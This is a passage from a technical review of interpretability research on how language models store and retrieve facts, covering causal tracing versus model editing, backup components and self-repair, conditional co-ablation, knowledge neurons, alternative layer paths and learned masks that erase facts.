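These results do not show that facts are more concentrated in Qwen3. Lu and colleagues restored components only at the last token of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer, and they state that the effects do not identify where knowledge is stored. When choosing experts, they also considered only those active for at least half of the facts used for the selection. This guards against chance results, but it excludes any expert that serves just a few facts, as a dedicated store would.

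### Tracing and editing

If a trace shows where a fact is stored, changing the weights there should be the best way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues used this idea to design ROME (rank-one model editing), which alters one MLP's output matrix so that the subject's vector retrieves a new answer. The method worked well at the layers that their average traces suggested.

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing effects predict editing success for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each fact at nine different layers, and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME in this model, stronger tracing effects went with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

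They then measured how much of the variation in editing success the choice of layer and the tracing effect each explain. For ROME, the layer alone explained 94.7 per cent, the tracing effect alone 1.6 per cent, and both together 94.8 per cent. They repeated the analysis with other editing methods and goals. These goals included erasing the right answer and making the model give the right answer on the noisy prompt, which is the task most similar to tracing.

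| Goal and method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer, ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| The same, scored on paraphrases | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Erase the right answer, ROME | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Erase the right answer, training one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Force the right answer onto the noisy prompt, training five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The last row shows the largest gain they found in the main edit score, 3.2 percentage points. Results were similar for the 74 concentrated facts, for a window of ten, for GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them.

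The headline figure for ROME is less striking than it looks, because the edits scored above 96 per cent at every layer except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from that one layer, which left little other variation for tracing to predict. This objection does not apply to the other rows, where success varied more and tracing still added almost nothing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact from a place where the model does not store it. Suppose that layers 16 to 20 add 6 points to the margin for "Paris". An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 points for "Rome" changes the answer, even if layer 6 held nothing about France's capital. Successful edits at many layers therefore don't show that a fact is widely spread. Hase and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with this explanation, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, so the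 place of an edit ought to matter.

They also argue that tracing finds where a run carries information about the fact, while editing finds where a change in the weights most influences the answer. On this view, a trace may be correct but useless for choosing a layer to edit, and a successful edit does not confirm a trace.

Niu and colleagues accept the mismatch but reject the broader conclusion that understanding a model's mechanism may not help to change its behaviour. They blame the mismatch on editing only the MLPs. If attention also helps to produce the answer, as the traces suggest, these edits change only part of the mechanism, and a better account of the whole circuit might still improve editing.

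In 2026, Park and Jo moved a four-layer edit through the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream and compared its average success with the average trace. The two rankings of layers had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working well above the layers the trace had identified. Even the agreement in LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it concerns averages over facts. A trace can identify the layers that are usually good to edit without showing which layer is best for a particular fact.

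## Finding backup components and alternative routes

Counting the separate sets of components that could supply a fact takes an experiment in stages, because a trace or an ablation curve can suggest that the fact is redundant but not how many such sets exist. The researcher finds a set of components that is enough to produce the answer, removes that set, and asks the question again. If the model still outputs "Paris", something outside the set can supply the fact, and the researcher then looks for components that matter more than they did before the removal.

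The table shows the results of applying the first stage to the small networks. The overlapping network is Marichal's, which needs (A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C and D).

| Network | Sufficient set removed | Answer afterwards | Components that now matter on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | A, B, C and D | Lost | None |
| Parallel | A | Survives | None, because any one of B, C and D is enough |
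| Paired | A and B | Survives | C and D |
| Overlapping | A and B | Lost | None |

Removing a whole sufficient set distinguishes the paired network from the overlapping one, which counting random removals could not do. One stage of removal may be too few, however. In the parallel network, the last component starts to matter only after the researcher has removed the other three.

### Self-repair without a backup

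Wang and colleagues found the first backup components in GPT-2 small, while studying how the model works out which of two people received something. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation when they removed whole layers from a model answering CounterFact prompts, and named it the Hydra effect. They traced part of it to MLPs that normally cancel some of what earlier layers contribute, but cancel less when those layers are removed.

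Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any later component. Then

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The experiments used resample ablation on models from several families, with a million tokens of text for the smaller models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

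Some of this compensation came from LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then for a head with no later components except the final LayerNorm

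change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling makes up for 0.19 of the lost 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. They call the figure directional, partly because they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100 per cent. Elsewhere they describe the 30 per cent as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

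This kind of repair gives almost no information about redundancy. The final LayerNorm multiplies the logits of all tokens by nearly the same factor, so it can't put "Paris" back in first place once "Rome" has overtaken it. The repair also looks much smaller when measured by the logit difference. If "Paris" leads by 2 points, a factor of 1.02 adds only 0.04 to the lead.

Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that oppose the correct answer less after an ablation. In Llama-7B, they ablated one head on the tokens where it contributed most. In over 40 per cent of cases, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's contribution. The neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten that repaired most on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. Many of the strongest had been lowering the correct token's logit and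 lowered it less after the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues' dose analysis explains this pattern without any backup.

The evidence for real backups is better in the task with two people. Some of the heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups do the same job as the primary heads on other text. They also start doing it when a researcher gives them the residual stream that the primary heads normally receive. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can respond to the same signal, and that the earliest one usually responds first and makes the others unnecessary. They note that some basic kinds of head don't seem to have such substitutes.

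### Conditional co-ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) automated the search for backup components in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The researcher supplies a primary set of components, S, and the algorithm looks for other components whose removal has a larger effect once S has been removed.

1. Run the intact model and save its logits and probabilities.
2. Ablate each candidate on its own and measure how much the logits change.
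3. Ablate all of S together and save the new logits as a second baseline.
4. Ablate S and one candidate together, for each candidate in turn, and measure the further change from the second baseline.
5. Subtract each candidate's result in step 2 from its result in step 4, and rank the candidates by the difference.

To measure a change, they average over the whole vocabulary:

size of change = sum of p(v − m)²

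Here v is the change in a token's logit, p is that token's probability in the intact model, and m is the average of v weighted by p. The method therefore doesn't require the right answer. With n candidates, it takes 2n + 2 runs over the prompts. For the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, this took six minutes on one graphics processor.

In the paired network with S = {A}, removing C or D has no effect while A is present but erases the answer once A is removed, so both rise to the top of the ranking. B does not, because removing A has already broken its route. In the parallel network, no component rises, because removing A and any one other component still leaves two. A fact with three or more complete copies can therefore look as if it had no backup, unless the researcher puts all but one of the copies into S.

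Gong and colleagues prove that some backups cannot be detected until S is removed. They construct a model in which a backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect until then. When S is a single component, removing it changes a candidate's ablation effect by the loss from removing both components together minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone. This is the same comparison that revealed interchangeable components on ablation curves. When S is larger, the change is the sum of all the interactions between the candidate and the members of S.

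### How well it finds known backups

The main test used GPT-2 small and the task with two people. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should output "Mary". The task requires identifying a name already in the sentence rather than recalling a fact. Gong and colleagues chose it because Wang and colleagues had documented three primary heads and eight backups for it, and no comparable list exists for any other task.

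They put the three primary heads in S and ranked the other 141. The score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a known backup, so a random ranking would score about 0.5 on average.

| Replacement | Single ablation | Conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resample | 0.691 | 0.961 |
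| Random values with the same mean and variance | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The subtraction matters because, without it, heads that were important all along stayed near the top of the ranking. Ranking heads only by their effect after removing S therefore gave 0.758 with zero ablation.

Even with a score of 0.941, only four of the eight known backups were in the top eight, and about six were in the top 20. Dividing the later effect by the earlier one, instead of subtracting, put all eight in the top 20. A method that looks for heads that tend to be active together with the primary heads, without ablating anything, scored 0.93, so these backups were fairly detectable in the intact model.

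The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the primary heads. Gong and colleagues addressed this with a second list of five dormant heads, chosen only from measurements on the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list. Three of the five heads were also on the original list, so the two tests are not independent.

### Controls for the wrong set and for LayerNorm

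Removing any three heads disturbs a model, and the disturbance alone might make some late heads matter more. To test this, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the primary set in damage to the task, change in the output and depth in the model. With these sets as S, the score on new prompts averaged about 0.40, compared with 0.94 for the primary set. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. Adding four unrelated heads to the primary set lowered the score to 0.74, so errors in S still matter.

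They then recorded LayerNorm's divisors in the intact run and reused them in the ablated runs to prevent rescaling. The score rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The known backups kept 81 per cent of their growth, while the average growth for other heads fell below zero. Rescaling had been adding noise to the ranking, and freezing the divisors would be an easy precaution in a study of facts.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the selected heads compensate for losing the primary heads. They removed the primary heads and held eight others at their outputs from the intact run, so that those eight could not respond to the loss. The margin for the right name fell by 0.90 when the eight were the heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest, and by 0.27 on average when they were chosen at random. The standard deviation across random sets was 0.37, so a single random set would be a poor control.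 The test also doesn't distinguish a backup from a component that has merely stopped opposing the answer, because holding either one at its old output lowers the margin.

When Gong and colleagues removed the eight selected heads along with the primary ones, the comparison with random sets of the same size was less favourable. On a typical prompt, the resulting margin differed by 0.99 from the margin after removing the documented backups, compared with 1.24 for random sets. They call the match close, but it is only modestly better than the match for random sets.

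### Where the compensation came from

The three primary heads together contributed 2.52 to the margin for the right name, but removing them lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Gong and colleagues measured what the other heads contributed before and after the three were removed.

| Heads | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three primary heads | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
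| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

About half of the compensation came from heads outside the documented list. Their combined effect had previously been to lower support for the right name, and the first 0.77 of their 1.16 gain only cancelled that effect. Adding up all the compensation would therefore overstate how much of the task the backups took over.

Removing all eleven documented heads lowered the margin by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67), whereas removing random sets of eleven heads lowered it by roughly the sum of theirs. Even without the documented heads, the model preferred the right name on 71 per cent of the prompts. The documented backups are real, but other components can also support the answer, and a count of routes would have to include them.

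The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Across twelve tests on four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, the ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with each head's contribution to the repair. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the heads that continue a repeated sequence, then removed ten more. Removing the ten selected by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random sets in every model, but removing the ten ranked highest by single ablation did even more damage in three of them. None of these tests measured factual recall.

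### Degenerate knowledge neurons

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) make the most direct claim that neurons store facts redundantly, in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*. They studied multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, and borrowed the term "degenerate" from biology, where it describes different structures that can perform the same function. They call a set of neurons degenerate for a fact if suppressing any part of the set barely lowers the answer's probability but suppressing all of it lowers that probability a lot.

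Testing every set would take too long, so their algorithm considers only pairs:

1. Find the fact's knowledge neurons with a gradient method.
2. Suppress each one alone, and keep those that lower the probability by no more than a low threshold.
3. Suppress every pair of the neurons that remain, and record the pairs that lower it by more than a high threshold.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons in a recorded pair store the same fact. The small networks show that this doesn't follow.

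| Network | Pairs the algorithm would record | Separate sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | None | A, B, C and D, each on its own |
| Paired | AC, AD, BC, BD | AB and CD |
| Overlapping | AB, AC, AD, BC | No two are separate |

The algorithm finds erasing sets of two components, not copies of a fact. In the paired network, it would record A and C, although neither can produce the answer alone. In the overlapping network, it would record A and B, which work together to produce the answer. It would find nothing in the parallel network, although that network is the most redundant of the three.

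Using probability as the score can produce another kind of false positive. In the earlier example of two components with equal, independent contributions, removing one lowered the probability by 4.5 percentage points and removing both lowered it by 50. With thresholds of 5 and 40 points, the algorithm would classify two such neurons as degenerate, although neither compensates for the other. Chen and colleagues do not give the thresholds they used.

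The gradient step causes the opposite error. A perfectly dormant backup does not affect the answer in the intact model, so it would not be on the list of knowledge neurons the algorithm draws its pairs from.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, revised the definition to bring it much closer to redundancy. Each set must now be enough to express the fact on its own, and suppressing all the sets must make the fact disappear. To find such sets, they grouped the knowledge neurons into clusters, treating neurons with strong connecting weights as close together, and kept the clusters that were stable and gave the answer a high enough probability.

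In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's clusters lowered the answer's probability by an average of 9.3 per cent of its original value, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6 per cent. An answer with a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.54 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. On the same test, suppressing both neurons in the pairs from the 2023 method lowered the probability by only 0.9 per cent.

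The pattern is consistent with redundancy but does not establish it. A probability of 0.27 may still be the highest of any token, so the model may not have lost the fact. A plateau followed by a drop can also come from the flat part of the probability scale, where changes in the logits barely change the probability. The 2024 definition also does not require the clusters to be separate. If neurons 1 and 2 are enough, then neurons 1, 2 and 3 are enough too, but counting both sets would count one route twice. Repeating the test with logit differences and clusters that share no neurons would remove two of these doubts.

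### Alternative paths through the layers

Hochman and colleagues looked for redundancy in the layers that process the subject of a factual prompt. For each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they chose 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly with a single token. Their search used two operations on the subject's vectors.

Locking copies the vectors after one layer into all later layers, so further processing of the subject cannot affect the answer. The earliest layer at which the model still answers correctly marks the end of the path. This layer averaged 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen.

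Isolating tests whether a chosen list of layers is enough to produce the correct answer. The first layer on the list receives the subject's original token vectors, and each later one receives the output of the previous layer on the list. The layers in between receive vectors from a prompt about a different subject. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the other subject could be Bill Gates, so a failed test tends to give "English" instead of "German".

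The search is greedy, meaning it makes the best choice available at each step and never goes back. It starts at the token vectors and jumps to the highest layer that still gives the right answer. In the Merkel example, a jump to layer 5 fails but a jump to layer 4 works. From there the search jumps to layer 8 and continues until the subject needs no more processing.

These primary paths averaged 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen. The token vectors count as one step, so the paths contain about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. A third of the paths in Llama and 79 per cent in Qwen skipped at least one layer. The average path in Llama left out only 0.7 layers before its end.

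To find an alternative, Hochman and colleagues ran the search again and let the path end anywhere up to the last layer.

| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length, primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average length, alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average last layer, primary path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average last layer, alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

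This is good evidence that the models can process the same subject in more than one way and still recall the fact. It is weaker evidence that they store separate copies of the fact, because the second path only had to differ from the first. Both paths could depend on the same layer, as in the overlapping network, and removing that layer could erase the fact. Across all facts, the alternative paths used deeper layers more often, but that doesn't show how many individual facts have two paths with no layer in common.

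The location of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When Hochman and colleagues replaced the other subject's vectors in the skipped layers with a held-over copy of the real subject's vectors, the paths ended later, at layer 17.73 in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen, but their lengths barely changed. The researchers suggest that the conflicting vectors had forced the model to compute the answer earlier.

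Hochman and colleagues caution that their count of alternative paths is a lower bound, because the search is greedy and they ran it with only two limits on where a path could end. They also note that the intact model may never use these paths. The experiment forces vectors to skip many layers, which does not happen in a normal run, and the paths it reveals may be leftovers from training. An unused path still matters to someone who wants to remove a fact, because it could be used to recover the answer, but it is not evidence that the model would switch to that path by itself after losing the first.

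### Counting separate routes

Two searches can find at most two paths, however many exist. Hochman and colleagues found more by joining the start of a primary path to the end of an alternative one, which worked for 35.4 per cent of prompts in Llama and 32.8 per cent in Qwen. But the number of working paths can overstate redundancy, because paths can share components. If either A or B can perform the first step and either C or D the second, there are four paths (AC, AD, BC and BD), of which at most two share no components.

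A direct count for a fact would combine removal with a new search:

1. Find a sufficient set with one group of wordings, and drop any component it does not need.
2. Remove that set, and test the fact on other wordings along with the control facts.
3. If the fact survives, search the remaining components for another sufficient set, beginning with those whose effect has grown.
4. Remove this set as well, and continue until the answer disappears or the control facts begin to fail.
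5. Repeat the whole procedure from different starting sets, and keep the highest count.

Random sets of the same size should go through the same removals to control for general damage. Sets count as separate routes only if they share no components, whether they come from separate searches or from masks learned by an optimiser.

The result is a lower bound because an early choice can block better ones. Suppose a network can produce the answer with components A and B, B and C, or C and D. If the search finds and removes B and C first, neither A nor D can produce the answer alone, so the count is one. If it finds and removes A and B first, C and D remain, so the count is two. Step 5 matters because a greedy search that starts with B and C and never revisits that choice would miss the second route.

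The number of separate routes can't exceed the number of components in any erasing set. In this network, removing B and C erases the answer, so there are at most two separate routes, and a search that finds two has found them all. In a real model, the number of routes found may be far below the size of the smallest known erasing set, and a researcher can then report only a range.

If the model still produces the answer after the last removal but the researcher can't find another set, the count is one higher than the number of sets removed. This is because the rest of the model is enough to produce the answer, even if the researcher can't narrow it down.

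## Finding the smallest set of parameters whose removal erases a fact

A small set of parameters whose removal erases a fact is worth finding because it limits how many separate routes the fact can have. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) searched for such a set among a model's weights in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*. They trained a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which weights to keep and which to remove. Their numbers are out of date because they used the GPT-2 models of 2019, but researchers have since adapted the method to much larger models.

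### Training a mask

Gradient descent works by small adjustments, and a list of zeros and ones doesn't allow any. Bayazit and colleagues therefore gave each weight an adjustable number l, which they converted into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(l + noise) / τ))

The noise is random and makes the search try different combinations. The constant τ sets how sharply the scores move towards 0 or 1. Training then repeats four steps, 40,000 times for GPT-2 small:

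1. Compute the score of every weight.
2. Set to zero every weight whose score is above 0.5.
3. Run the remaining model on the target facts, on control facts and on ordinary text, and compute a loss.
4. Adjust every l to reduce the loss.

The threshold in step 2 has no useful slope, so the gradient calculation ignores it and uses the continuous score. The weights never change.

The loss has four terms. Three of them use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

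- **Suppression** is the distance between the remaining model's prediction on the target facts and a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely.
- **Maintenance on facts** is the distance between the original and remaining models' predictions on control facts.
- **Maintenance on text** is the same distance on Wikipedia text.
- **Sparsity** is the average score without the noise, which rises with the number of weights removed.

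Using GPT-2 small, Bayazit and colleagues tested what each term does by training without it. The table shows the resulting changes in perplexity. For a one-token answer, perplexity is one divided by the answer's probability, averaged over the facts on a logarithmic scale.

| Losses used | Weights removed | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.4% | +378 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
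| No suppression | 0.5% | −7 | −3.2 | +0.2 |
| No maintenance on facts | 0.2% | +21,141 | +1,698 | +0.2 |
| No maintenance on text | 0.8% | +260 | +9.0 | +25.9 |

When the search did not have to preserve the control facts, it found a set one-seventh the size that damaged the target facts far more, but it also damaged the control facts. The smallest set that erases a fact is therefore smaller if it is allowed to erase other facts too, so a reported size means little unless the researcher states which control facts had to be preserved.

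### What the masks removed from GPT-2

The target facts came from WordNet, a dictionary of how concepts relate, and ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge. A typical prompt is "A cafe is a type of", with the answer "restaurant". Each search targeted a group of linked facts, 14 on average. The results for the seven WordNet groups in GPT-2 small are averages over three random seeds, which determine the noise.

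| Removed | Share removed | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weight mask | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Learned neuron mask | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The weight masks left 98.6 per cent of the weights in place. Removing the rest damaged the target facts much more than removing random sets of the same size, and did almost no damage elsewhere. Larger versions of GPT-2 showed the same pattern, with average rises of 256 to 5,780 on the target facts and about 3 on the control facts.

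The sets contain many weights, even though they are a small share of those searched. The search covered only the attention and MLP weights in the upper six of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. Each layer has 12 × 768² of these weights, or about 7.1 million, so the search covered about 42.5 million. A share of 1.4 per cent is therefore about 600,000 weights, for 14 facts. That averages about 42,000 weights per fact, but the facts in a group are related and may depend on the same weights. The total of 600,000 is too large to be a useful limit on the number of separate routes.

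The rises in perplexity also make the changes look larger than they are. On WordNet, the average log-probability of the right answer fell by 1.1, so a typical answer kept about a third of its probability. On ConceptNet, perplexity rose from 429 to 1,065, so a typical answer's probability fell from 0.23 per cent to 0.09 per cent. The right answer's average rank among all tokens was already 291 before the removal, and it dropped to 927. Low probabilities are expected because many words can follow "A cafe is a type of", but they also mean that the model hardly expressed many of these facts before the removal. The masks made the answers less likely, but calling them erasing sets somewhat overstates their effect.

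The evidence from other wordings is weaker still. Bayazit and colleagues tested three groups of facts on 20 wordings not used in training, and perplexity rose by between 492 and 916. But they had trained on the wording that suited the model best for each fact, and the intact model's average perplexity on the other wordings was already 3,231. If that average holds for these three groups, perplexity rose by 15 to 28 per cent, whereas it at least doubled for the same groups on the wordings used in training.

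### Repeating the search

If a mask shows where a model stores a fact, a second search should find roughly the same weights. Bayazit and colleagues ran the search with three seeds for each of three groups of facts. On average, only 3.7 per cent of the weights that appeared in any of a group's three masks appeared in all three.

This overlap is still far larger than chance would produce. Each mask contained about 1.2 per cent of the weights, and three random sets of that size would share about 0.005 per cent of their combined weights. Part of the difference arises because the masks tend to include weights from the same parts of the model, especially a few attention heads in the seventh and twelfth layers. Chang and Bergen used a fairer baseline when they compared two kinds of mask in Pythia 1B. Their random sets had the same number of weights in each block of the model as the real masks, and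 the real overlap was still 15.3 times as large. Bayazit and colleagues report no such comparison.

The reported overlap between masks for three different groups of facts, trained with the same seed, was 3.56 per cent, almost the same as for one group of facts with three seeds. The shared weights therefore seem to depend little on which facts the search targeted. They may be involved in processing something that all the prompts have in common, such as the phrase "is a type of". The shared seed could also have raised the overlap between different groups, so a cleaner comparison would use a different seed for each group.

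Bayazit and colleagues then removed combinations of the three masks.

| Weights removed | Share removed | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mask (average) | 1.2% | +379.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Those in all three masks | 0.1% | +7.9 | +3.7 | +2.1 |
| Those in at least two | 0.5% | +4.9 | +4.5 | +1.1 |
| Those in any mask | 3.1% | +1,984.4 | +44.9 | +4.7 |

Removing all three masks together raised the effect on the target facts about fivefold, while removing only the weights they share did almost nothing. These figures need some caution because the paper's text gives a sixfold rise, and a rise of 30 to 40 on the control facts, neither of which matches the table. The paper also prints identical numbers for combining the masks of different groups of facts, so one of the two sets of results is probably a copying mistake.

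### Three explanations for the low overlap

The masks approximate erasing sets, not copies of a fact, so the result doesn't show that the model stores the facts redundantly, although Elhelo and colleagues cite it among the evidence for redundancy. Many separate erasing sets are typical of the series network, which has no spare route. Because every sufficient set must include a component from each erasing set, three erasing sets with nothing in common would show that the model needs at least three components to express the fact, which is a lower limit on how widely the fact is spread.

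The low overlap could arise without redundancy if the fact has a single retrieval route that can break in many places. Suppose that 10,000 weights each add 0.001 to the score of "Paris", which reaches 10, and that "Rome" scores 7. Removing any set of slightly more than 3,000 of those weights puts "Rome" ahead. If three searches each picked such a set at random, about 4 per cent of their combined weights would appear in all three sets, which is close to the figure for GPT-2. Removing only those shared weights would barely lower the score of "Paris".

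The third possibility is noise in the search. For one group of facts, the rise in perplexity ranged from 39 to 1,406 depending on the seed, so some searches ended at much worse solutions than others. The masks may therefore include many weights that don't matter. If the figures in the table are right, however, the masks can't all consist of the same small essential core plus random extras, because removing the weights they share would then have erased the facts.

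Applying all three masks together gives a rough test of redundancy. The reported falls in log-probability imply that the intact model's perplexity on these facts was about 180. One mask multiplied it by about 3, and all three together by about 12. If the masks had independent effects, their losses in log-probability would add, and the three together would have multiplied the perplexity by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. The joint loss was smaller than the sum of the separate losses, whereas interchangeable backups would have made it larger. The fivefold rise looks like evidence of backups only because perplexity grows exponentially with the loss in log-probability. This calculation relies on averages and a doubtful table, but the sixfold rise in the text would lead to the same conclusion.

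The most likely explanation is therefore that many weights contribute to the fact, so a search can weaken it by removing many different sets of them, with some noise in the results. An easy further check would be to run a second search that excludes the weights in the first mask, then a third that excludes the weights in both, and record how the effect changes from mask to mask. Counting copies of the fact directly would still require finding separate sets of weights that are each sufficient to produce it.

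### Neurons, and training after the removal

Bayazit and colleagues also ran the search over whole neurons, with the mask keeping or removing all the weights that read from a neuron together. These masks were larger, and on WordNet they damaged the control facts more than random sets of neurons did. The researchers suggest that single neurons take part in many facts, so a search can't remove one fact without affecting others. The weight masks partly support this, because they never removed all the weights of any neuron.

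The neuron masks were more repeatable, with an overlap of 34 to 44 per cent between seeds. Larger masks overlap more by chance, but these contained only about 5 per cent of the neurons, so that effect is small. Removing the neurons common to all three seeds raised perplexity by 64 on the target facts and by only 3.5 on the control facts. So there may be a small repeatable core of neurons, although it accounts for only part of the suppression.

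A mask shows what the model can't do immediately after the removal. Bayazit and colleagues also trained the remaining model on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions. The masks targeted facts connected with 363 of the test questions. The table gives accuracy on those questions and the change from the intact model in percentage points.

| What the training could change | Intact model | Random weights removed | Neuron mask removed | Weight mask removed |
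|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new answer layer only | 37.2% | −3.2 | −6.6 | −14.4 |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 48.7% | −1.8 | +1.3 | −4.0 |
| All weights | 42.8% | +2.4 | +1.5 | −3.6 |

When only the answer layer could change, the weight mask reduced accuracy to 22.8 per cent, just above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. When more of the model could change, accuracy mostly recovered after the weight mask and fully recovered after a neuron mask. The remaining loss with the weight mask was about 4 points, or some 14 questions. The training questions were different from the target questions, so the model must have recovered some knowledge from the remaining weights or found other ways to choose an answer.

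Another test split the target facts in half and trained a mask for each half. With only the answer layer trained, each mask lowered accuracy more on its own half (by 15.1 and 9.9 points) than on the other half (by 7.0 and 7.3). With all the weights trained, only one of the two masks did this.

### One fact in one question format

In June 2026, Elhelo and colleagues adapted the method to models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, to find their sets of heads and neurons for one fact in one question format. They kept the sparsity term and replaced the others with three tests:

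- **Necessity.** With the selected components set to zero, the probability of the right answer should fall to the chance level for the format. In formats with options, a further term moves the lost probability to the wrong options, so that the model still picks one.
- **Sufficiency.** With the subject's name replaced by a placeholder, copying in the selected components' activations from the intact prompt should restore the answer's original probability.
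- **Specificity.** Neither intervention should affect other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.

The masks were selective in the largest model, Gemma-2-27B, as they were in OLMo-2 7B. Accuracy on the targets fell by 10 to 93 per cent, and the other results changed by no more than 2 per cent. Training all the masks for one fact takes about ten hours on one graphics processor.

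Removing neurons worked here but failed in GPT-2 small, and any of three differences could be responsible. Elhelo and colleagues targeted one fact at a time instead of 14, they used models with many more neurons, and they measured accuracy, which can miss partial damage to the controls.

Elhelo and colleagues argue that their results rule out a shared store with a separate readout for each format. Removing part of the store should damage the fact in every format, and removing a readout should damage every fact in that format. But a mask can include both part of the store and a readout, and accuracy would not reveal this. Suppose a mask selects two groups of components. One group adds 5 to the margin for facts about France in every format, and the other adds 5 for every fact asked as an open question.

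| Fact and format | Intact margin | Both groups removed | Name replaced | Both groups restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, open question | 8 | −2 | −8 | 2 |
| France, multiple choice | 8 | 3 | −8 | −3 |
| Germany, open question | 8 | 3 | −8 | −3 |
| Germany, multiple choice | 8 | 8 | −8 | −8 |

The removal makes the model fail only the open question about France, and the restoration corrects only that answer. The mask therefore passes all three tests when they are scored by accuracy, even though every component in it also contributes to many other answers. Training on probabilities would not necessarily prevent this, because a logit margin of 3 between two candidates still gives the higher one a probability of 0.95. Reporting the logit differences for the controls would show whether this happens in practice.

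The low overlap between formats is evidence against this explanation, since masks for the same fact should share components from the common store. When Elhelo and colleagues let the masks overlap freely, those for different formats shared an average of 5 per cent of their combined neurons, compared with 0.4 per cent for random sets from the same layers. But if the store has many interchangeable parts, searches could select different ones each time. No baseline is given for the overlap between two searches for the same fact in the same format. In GPT-2, repeated searches for the same facts found largely different weights, so a low overlap between formats may not be due to the difference in format.

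Elhelo and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on masks. They tested 105 versions of OLMo-3 7B saved during training and recorded when the model learned each fact in each format. If all formats used one store, a fact that the model can recall in one format should be available in any other format it has mastered. In 47.9 per cent of 1,031 cases, the model learned the fact late or never in the other format. This counts against a store that is equally accessible from every format. However, they considered a format mastered once the model reliably answered a quarter of the facts in it, so weak command of the format may explain some of the delays.

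### The entanglement score

Some masks separated their target from everything else better than others. Elhelo and colleagues summarise this in one number, the average of three shares:

entanglement = ((1 − drop on the target) + change on other facts + change in other formats) / 3

The score uses accuracy rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A mask that cuts accuracy on the target fact by 80 per cent, and changes it by 4 per cent on other facts and 6 per cent on other formats, scores (0.20 + 0.04 + 0.06) / 3, or 0.10. A perfect mask scores 0.

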